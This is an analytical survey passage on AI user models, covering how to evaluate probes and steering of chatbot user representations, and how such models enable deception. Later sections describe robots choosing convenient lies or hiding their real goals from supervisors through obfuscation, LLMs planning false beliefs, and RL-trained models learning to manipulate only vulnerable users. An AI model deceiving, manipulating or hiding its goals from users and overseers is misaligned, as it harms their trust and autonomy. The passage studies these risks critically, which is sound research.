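Garg's result does not show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a user model, because a chatbot that had inferred who it was talking to and one that only tracked telltale words could both score about 0.98. To tell them apart, researchers would need conversations in which the wording does not give the attribute away. Garg shows that probes can pass this kind of test on other topics. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers to detect whether a statement is true correctly classified 97% of Spanish–English translations, while a wording classifier trained on the same comparisons got 49%.

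### New conversations and new people

A model can also beat a baseline on familiar data and do worse on other data. When Garg trained the wording classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for economic status. So part of what it had learned was GPT-3.5's writing style. Comparing the probes with the classifier on this split would be more useful than the original comparison, but Garg gives no figures for the probes.

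*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop, measured in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts every category equally. Probes trained on prompts that began with a statement about the user, such as "I don't have much money", scored 0.98–0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations, where guessing would score about 0.34. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70–0.72 there. The comparison between prompts and conversations is not entirely fair, because the right answer was defined differently. For the prompts it was what the user had stated, and for the conversations it was the language model's own answer when asked about the user.

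Chen and colleagues tested their probes on real people. They built a dashboard that displays the chatbot's apparent model of the user during a conversation, and 19 people used it while asking the chatbot for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, 78% of the dashboard's inferences about their age, gender and level of education were correct.

This figure also needs a baseline. All 19 participants had a college degree, at least 17 belonged to the dashboard's "adult" group (18 to 64), and 11 were women. Guessing "adult, female, college-educated" every time would have been right at least 82% of the time, or at least 77% with "male" instead of "female". The dashboard's score is therefore little evidence that the probes could tell these people apart, though it is not a failure, because the dashboard had no advance information that everyone would be a graduate. Accuracy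 improved during the conversations, but every attribute started as "unknown", so a system that gradually settled on the same guess for everyone would have improved too.

An average can also hide differences between groups. Over all turns, the dashboard was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women.

### Calibration

Many systems attach a confidence to their inferences. Chen and colleagues' dashboard, for example, shows a percentage for each attribute. To check these percentages, researchers group the predictions by confidence and calculate the share of each group that was correct. If the system is calibrated, about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct.

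Overconfidence can cancel out the benefit of accurate predictions. Suppose a system is 90% confident in every prediction but is right only 70% of the time. Its Brier score (lower is better) is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Guessing 50% every time would get the same score. An assistant that used these confidence levels to decide whether to ask a question or act would also ask too rarely.

Good calibration does not show that a system can distinguish one user from another. A dashboard that gave all 19 participants a 58% chance of being female would have been perfectly calibrated, because 11 of the 19 were women. It therefore makes sense to report calibration alongside accuracy and compare the Brier score with that of a constant guess.

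Another useful test is to change the question slightly and see whether the system gives the same answer. Holmov and colleagues asked three language models multiple-choice questions about users, varying the wording and the order of the options. On average, only 72–78% of the answers matched the model's most common answer for that user and attribute. A confidence estimate from a single version of the question would not reflect this variation.

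### Changing the model

The chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man in the dashboard study, and the dashboard showed that it had classified him as female. The probe misidentified his gender but apparently captured how the chatbot was treating him. Researchers can test whether a system relies on a representation of the user by changing the representation and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes.

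Chen and colleagues changed the chatbot's model of the user by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the chatbot's activations. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question under two opposite settings of the attribute, and GPT-4 matched the answers to the settings. It was right 93–100% of the time with the control probes and 80–93% of the time with the reading probes, compared with 50% by chance. The reading probes were better at reading attributes but worse at changing behaviour, so a probe's accuracy doesn't reliably show what the model uses.

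Some of the interventions changed the content of the chatbot's answers as well as their style. When the researchers set the user's economic status to low in the chatbot's activations, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had suggested some before. Such effects are better evidence for a user model than the probes' accuracy. But the numbers added to the activations may partly represent a topic, such as women's fashion, rather than a belief about the user. The main results also include no comparison with random changes to the activations.

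Holmov and colleagues include that comparison. Their method, Belief Self-Distillation, extracts a compact representation of the user in four steps:

1. Show a language model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income and trust in AI. Average its answers over the different versions of each question.
2. Take the model's activations at the end of the conversation, h, and compress them from 4,096 numbers to 128: v = Ah.
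3. Give a second copy of the model only the question, and add the compressed information to its activations: h_new = h_copy + Bv.
4. Adjust A and B until the second copy gives each answer with about the same probability as the first.

The language model stays the same throughout. The second copy is not given the conversation, so v is its only source of information about this particular user.

To edit the representation, the researchers average v over users whom the model considers male, do the same for those it considers female, and take the difference. They then use B to add this difference to the model's activations. They tested 86 such changes, with 50 conversations for each, and counted how often the model's answer about the user changed:

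| Model | Editing the compact representation | Editing the original activations | Adding a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% |

The 51% effect in Qwen3 is less striking given that a random vector of the same size had an effect of 27%. Still, the compact representation did clearly better than random vectors in all three models.

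The edits were not very precise. In Llama-3.1, an edit aimed at one attribute also changed 37% of the answers about the other twelve, so making the user "female" might also change their apparent income. Some of these side effects could reflect links between attributes in the model's representation of users. The researchers also used whichever edit strength worked best for each method, so all the percentages may be somewhat high.

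The main limitation is that the method learns to control answers to multiple-choice questions about the user, and the test uses the same kind of question. The test is good evidence that the representation affects the model's answers to questions about users. It is less clear whether the model uses the representation when it recommends a film or plans a trip. Holmov and colleagues give examples in which an edit changed a recommendation or the main character of a story, but they do not measure how often this happens.

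### Benefit to users

Even an accurate user model that affects a system's behaviour may not help anyone. To test whether it helps, researchers need to compare people using the system with and without the model, as Reddy and colleagues did with Lunar Lander. Preferably, they should also compare the model with a simpler form of help.

Instead of making such a comparison, researchers often test a model's theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In a typical test, a language model reads a short story and answers a question about what one of the characters believes. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined whether gains on these tests carry over to conversations. They used four techniques that improve scores on story tests. Two are prompts to take the other person's perspective or to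 think ahead about what may happen. The other two are extra training, by example or by reinforcement learning. They applied all four to Llama-3.1-8B and all but reinforcement learning to GPT-4o.

They first tested the models on simulated conversations:

| Task and measure | GPT-4o | Best version | Llama-3.1-8B | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems with a user (% correct) | 83.18 | 83.43 | 71.38 | 70.98 |
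| Mental health conversations (rating) | 7.37 | 7.58 | 7.37 | 7.49 |
| Emotional support (rating) | 7.36 | 7.54 | 7.45 | 7.53 |

The improvements in the last two rows are statistically significant, but none of the techniques significantly improved problem-solving, document editing or coding. Reinforcement learning also lowered Llama's ratings for ethical conduct by 0.35 and 0.40 in the two kinds of support conversation.

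Gong and colleagues then asked 100 people to discuss a problem of their choice, such as a job crisis or academic pressure. In each of three rounds, participants ranked anonymous replies from the different versions of one model. They had no significant preference among the versions of GPT-4o (p = 0.52) or of Llama (p = 0.94).

This is a useful warning against treating a score on story tests as evidence of benefit, but it does not rule one out. The reply that a participant ranked first became part of the conversation, and all the versions then continued from there, so an advantage that builds over several turns, such as asking a good question early, would have been hard to detect. Participants also ranked replies only in support conversations, and people may prefer a reply that does not help them. Both models are now old, and newer ones might use the same techniques better.

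### Explanations for different audiences

A user model may also help a system adapt its explanations to the reader. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS, a system that explains plans for teams of robots and people. It models the reader's attention and understanding as hidden states, chooses a tone, level of detail and format that the reader is likely to accept, and has a language model write the explanation.

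The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 72 explanations of two plans, one for a construction site and one for a farm. The explanations were for AI experts, experts in finance or administration, or non-experts. Five computer scientists then had to say who each explanation was for:

| Intended audience | Construction: correct | Agriculture: correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 44.0% | 90% |
| Finance or administration experts | 55.0% | 56.7% |
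| Non-experts | 36.7% | 23.3% |
| Reported overall | 49.8% | 62.4% |

Guessing among the three audiences would be right 33% of the time, so readers noticed some of the adaptation. But they recognised the farm explanations for non-experts less often than they would have by guessing, perhaps because these still used terms such as "Pareto optimality". The overall figures are higher than the averages of the three rows, which are about 45% and 57%. The construction figures also contradict Vázquez and colleagues' conclusion that explanations for AI experts were the easiest to recognise in both settings.

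Recognising the intended audience tests whether the adaptation is visible, but an explanation clearly written for beginners could still confuse them. In a separate study, 32 people rated an explanation's tone, detail and format, chose the settings they preferred, and then rated a new explanation written to those settings. For the construction plan, 40 of the 96 ratings went up, 26 stayed the same and 30 went down, even though people had chosen the settings themselves. The declines suggest that stated preferences are a poor guide or that the language model did not follow them well.

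Most participants also said the second explanation improved their understanding of the plan. But they had already read one explanation of it, and no comparison group read a second explanation without the new settings.

Readers' opinions also cannot show whether an explanation is true. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (Bauer, Gachot and colleagues, 2025) reviewed eight studies and found that all involved human participants, but none examined whether the explanations matched the robot's actual reasoning. One way to check is to change the fact the explanation cites. If the warehouse robot explains that it is going to the station because its box is fragile, researchers can give it a sturdy box, keep the battery full and see whether it still goes.

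### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can write down exactly what a study claims about its user model, then look for the matching check in the table below. If the study did not run that check, the claim is untested, even if the study's other results are good.

| Claim | What to check | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The method can recover what users want or believe | Tests on simulated users who fit its assumptions and on others who do not, with a realistic amount of data | Large errors for users who fit the assumptions, or a sharp rise in errors after a small departure from them |
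| The model predicts what individuals do | Tests on new people and tasks, against the most common answer and a classifier that uses only surface features | Accuracy no better than the stronger baseline |
| Its confidence is reliable | The share of correct predictions at each level of confidence, and the Brier score of a constant guess | Predictions with 90% confidence that are right far less often, or a Brier score no better than the constant guess |
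| The system relies on the model | Edits to the representation, random edits of the same size, and effects on ordinary replies | Random edits that work as well, or replies that stay the same |
| The model helps users | Random assignment of people to the system with the model, without it, and with a simpler form of help | Outcomes no better than with the simpler help, in a study large enough to detect a useful difference |
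| The explanations are true | Changes to the cited fact, with everything else held constant | Behaviour that stays the same when the explanation implies that it should change |

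## When a user model is used against the user

A system can use a model of which explanations a user will accept to predict which lies would work. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019) gives the example of a personal assistant whose model of its user is good enough to get them to eat healthily by telling white lies.

### Truths and lies from the same search

A system that chooses messages by their cost and by how many odd steps they leave unexplained does not check whether the messages are true. It can choose a false message unless the designer excludes false messages from its options.

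Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, use the example of a robot that has to photograph a swimming pool in a damaged building. Rubble blocks the direct routes, so the robot plans to go the long way round. Its supervisor has only the original floor plan and asks why. Each of these answers would make the robot's route look like the best one:

| Answer | Changes to the supervisor's model | True? |
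|---|---|---|
| There is rubble in two places | 2 | Yes |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | No |
| Rubble blocks that door | 1 | No |
| There is a monster in that area | 1 | No |

If every change has the same cost, the search will pick one of the lies, because the truth takes two changes.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati call the first lie a lie of omission, because it denies something in the robot's own model. The other two are lies of commission, which add something false.

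Finding a lie can take more computation than finding a true explanation. A search for true explanations covers only combinations of the facts on which the two models differ, while a search that allows lies can cover combinations of all the facts in both. If each model has 20 facts and they differ on six, the first search covers 2⁶ = 64 combinations and the second can cover 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. But this gives users little protection, because the search can stop at the first lie that works. In their textbook, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that a language model could help come up with new lies.

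Chakraborti and Kambhampati then drop the requirement that the decision be the best one in the system's own model. They call the result persuasion, and it can justify a bad decision as easily as a good one.

### What makes the result an explanation

Two constraints separate an explanation from persuasion. The first, which model reconciliation already includes, is that every message must be a fact in the system's model. This rules out all three lies about the pool.

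The second is that the user should still accept the decision if they heard the facts the system left out, as they would after a minimally monotonic explanation. In the pool example, the supervisor accepts the true answer but later notices a collapsed wall that seems to open a shorter route. A different pair of facts would have ruled out that route from the start without lengthening the explanation.

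By this standard, the robot in the damaged-building example should have corrected the commander's mistake about a passage. If she learned that the passage was open, she would start to doubt the robot's route again.

Requiring explanations to be monotonic does not rule out every harmful omission. Suppose a navigation app recommends route B because a café there pays for the recommendation, and truthfully tells the driver that route A has roadworks. If the driver learned that the café pays and that the roadworks add only a minute, they would still understand why the app recommended B, but they would take A. So the system has to consider what the user wants, as well as whether its decision makes sense given its own goals.

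### Misleading without saying anything

Rules about messages do not cover behaviour. In another version of the pool story, the robot's real goal is to spend the rest of the day by the pool. It takes the direct route over the rubble, as the supervisor expects, so the supervisor has no reason to ask a question.

The textbook describes ways to plan such behaviour. Obfuscation means choosing actions that fit at least k possible goals. If the goals are independent and the system randomises its choice of decoy goals, even a perfectly rational observer has at most a 1/k chance of identifying the real goal. Deception goes further by making a false goal look the most likely.

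A system can also inform one observer while hiding its goal from another. Suppose there are two packages at factory A and two at factory B, and a truck has to deliver two of the four. One observer can see which factory each package came from, and the other cannot. If the truck loads both packages from A, the first observer knows exactly which ones it has, while the second has six possible pairs to consider. If it loads one from each factory, the first observer is left with four possible pairs.

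This has good uses, such as protecting a customer's privacy from strangers. But a system can use the same calculation to hide its goal from the user.

### When people accept a machine's lie

Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019), in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, asked 147 people to imagine searching a building for earthquake victims. In the first group, 49 people had a human teammate. In the second, 50 people judged a robot's behaviour towards its human teammate. In the third, 48 people had a robot teammate. They rated three kinds of behaviour:

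- Belief shaping: falsely reporting that an area is clear, so that the teammate searches elsewhere. Opinion split into two camps, with no significant difference between the groups.
- White lies: saying that a door is blocked because the true explanation would take longer. People were more receptive to this, and about 60% approved when the teammate was a robot.
- Manipulating the teammate's route: blocking their path so that they have to unlock a door the participant needs. People were ambivalent when both teammates were human, but about 60% approved when the teammate was a robot.

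Support for white lies disappeared when participants heard that their teammate would probably find out, except when the teammate was a robot. Many people also accepted a true explanation that had played no part in the planning, and only 15% of the first group objected to it.

The textbook concludes from this work that lay users seem open to deception by a machine if the deception is guaranteed to help the team. The survey is weak evidence for that. Participants either imagined deceiving a teammate or judged a robot that deceived someone else, but none imagined being deceived themselves. They were most accepting when the victim was a robot. The questions also stated that the lie would help.

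In practice, a system cannot be sure that a lie will help. If the supervisor believes there is no door by the pool, they may later send a rescuer the wrong way. Sreedharan and colleagues add that the system's own information may be wrong, and that people may be much more critical of a harmful lie than of an honest mistake.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with medicine, where doctors were once explicitly encouraged to hide things from patients. Support for this has fallen, and when deceptive treatment failed, courts almost always ruled against the doctor for not getting proper consent. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid deceiving users or get their consent in advance. Advance consent seems hard to make meaningful, because users have to agree to lies without knowing what they will be about.

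### Inducing beliefs by planning and acting

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can give someone a particular belief without talking to them. The model controls a simple world of people, rooms and objects. For example, it could make Liam wrongly believe that a coffee machine is in the kitchen by letting him see it there, sending him out and then moving the machine. Some tasks require giving someone a belief about another person's belief, or achieving up to three such goals at once.

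The researchers created 120 sets of goals and placed each in five settings, such as a hospital and a wedding reception, which gave 600 tasks. Forty people did 15 tasks each. The models also answered questions about stories in which the same beliefs arose. The results for the 440 tasks that involved false beliefs were:

| Model | Induced the beliefs | Answered questions about them correctly |
|---|---|---|
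| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 7.3% |

People scored between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Three of the models were much better at working out what someone would believe than at getting them to believe it, but GPT-5 did about equally well at both. So testing a model only with questions about a story can lead researchers to badly misjudge how well it could mislead someone.

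All the models were better at inducing true beliefs than false ones. This is not very reassuring, although Slater and colleagues call it a positive sign for alignment. People showed the same pattern, probably because inducing a false belief requires hiding something as well as showing something. The gap was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model tested, and stronger models have come out since.

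The tasks were much easier than deceiving a real person, because the characters went wherever the model sent them and never became suspicious. The researchers also told the models which beliefs to induce, so the study measured their ability to mislead, not their inclination.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Training can reward a model for manipulating people even if nobody intends it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

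Some invented scores show why training can favour this. Suppose an honest reply earns 0.5 from every user, while a manipulative reply earns 1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else:

| Strategy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Manipulate everyone | −0.96 |
| Be honest with everyone | 0.50 |
| Manipulate only the vulnerable 2% | 0.51 |

A model that cannot tell users apart gets the most reward by being honest, but once it can, it gets slightly more by manipulating the few users who are susceptible. Training will tend to reinforce this selective manipulation.

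This behaviour is hard to detect. A test with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable ones, and the average result may still be good in a larger test. A better test would compare the replies to the same request from pairs of simulated users who differ only in signs of vulnerability.

Williams and Carroll's results come from simulated users and from models that are now old, so they do not show how often deployed systems do this. Slater and colleagues' newer study did not involve training on feedback, but it found a large gap between older and newer models, which suggests that the ability to plan such manipulation has grown.

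### Consent, inspection and correction

A stored user model describes an identifiable person, so companies should treat it as personal data even if the system inferred everything in it. Users can have three kinds of control over it, each with limits.

Consent lets people decide what a system may collect and what it may use the data for. But someone who agrees to let a company store their chats has not necessarily agreed to let it infer their income or state of mind. An assistant that reads a user's email also learns about the senders, who have not consented.

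Inspection can alert people to a model they did not know about. The textbook argues that people would be much more guarded with social media platforms if they realised the platforms were profiling them. Inspection is easiest when the model consists of sentences. Most users would learn nothing from a list of 256 numbers, and they would need something like the user-model dashboard to see a model hidden in a chatbot's activations.

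Correction lets a user remove a false inference, such as an interest the system inferred from a phishing email. This should improve the system's help, but it does not protect the user from manipulation, because a more accurate user model is also more useful to a manipulator. Deleting a record also does not remove what a language model learned from it in training. Preventing misuse requires limits on what the system and its owner may do with the user model, and those limits must still apply if the owner changes.

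### The sale of Character.AI

The company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with AI characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts. State attorneys general said the chats included conversations with "therapist" characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address and, for users the company had flagged, a risk score, which is itself a small user model.

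Many Character.AI users may have been wrong about what would happen to their chats. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) describes a Justice Department filing on the issue. When users asked whether their conversations were private, the chatbot told them it would not share anything without their permission. The filing called the company's actual privacy policy "ambiguous" and noted that it seemed to allow the sale of at least some chats.

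The states asked for nine conditions on the use of the data, and Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reported that the draft contract included none of them. The company signed a contract on 16 November with a buyer called Smirks and Pangs, for $10 million. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) sets out its terms:

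- The court had to let the data move without any further consent.
- The company's promises about users' consent would expire when the sale closed.
- The buyer made no commitment on privacy or safety after that.

Forty-two attorneys general objected that the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data. Nguyen (2026) reported in *Keeping Kids Safe* that Oregon's attorney general had already secured a court-appointed monitor to review the sale.

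On 2 December, Character.ai announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says it is transferring user information so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories, and that it will not transfer any accounts or data of under-18s. The sale still needs court approval, and the hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

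The company has a point about continuity, since many users would be upset to lose their chats. But the buyer can keep the service running without permission to use the chats for anything else. The court could allow the transfer and still require the buyer to honour deletion requests and the old limits on use. Leaving out children's accounts is an improvement, although it may miss children who gave a false age. The 2.1 million accounts that the states attribute to minors are those whose users declared they were under 18, according to Rijo's *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats* (2026).

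The sale also includes the company's AI models. The Consumer Federation of America warned the judge that advertising technology firms and data brokers could exploit the chats. Rijo's *What the therapist bot heard* (2026) notes that the federation also raised the possibility of deleting models. If the company trained its models on users' chats, deleting only the chats would leave the buyer with whatever the models had learned from them.

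### Misleading people without a user model

A system that stored nothing about its users would avoid such disputes, but it could still mislead people by accident. Suppose the warehouse robot takes a fragile box to the station for inspection. When the employee asks why, it replies that the station recharges its battery. This is true, but the employee will probably conclude that the battery is low. To notice the problem, the robot needs some idea of how the employee will interpret the answer. Telling the employee everything would not solve it. As Sreedharan and colleagues point out in the warehouse paper, the robot's entire model could easily overwhelm the employee.

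Wrong assumptions about users can also be dangerous. The textbook says that early versions of Tesla's Autopilot seemed to rely on drivers returning to full alertness whenever the system ran into trouble, which led to catastrophic failures.

It therefore makes more sense to restrict what a user model may store and how a system may use it than to ban user models. A robot can often explain itself without keeping a record of each person, for example by using a labelling model trained on other people's answers. But its designers still have to exclude false messages from the options, because the model will recommend a lie if it works best.
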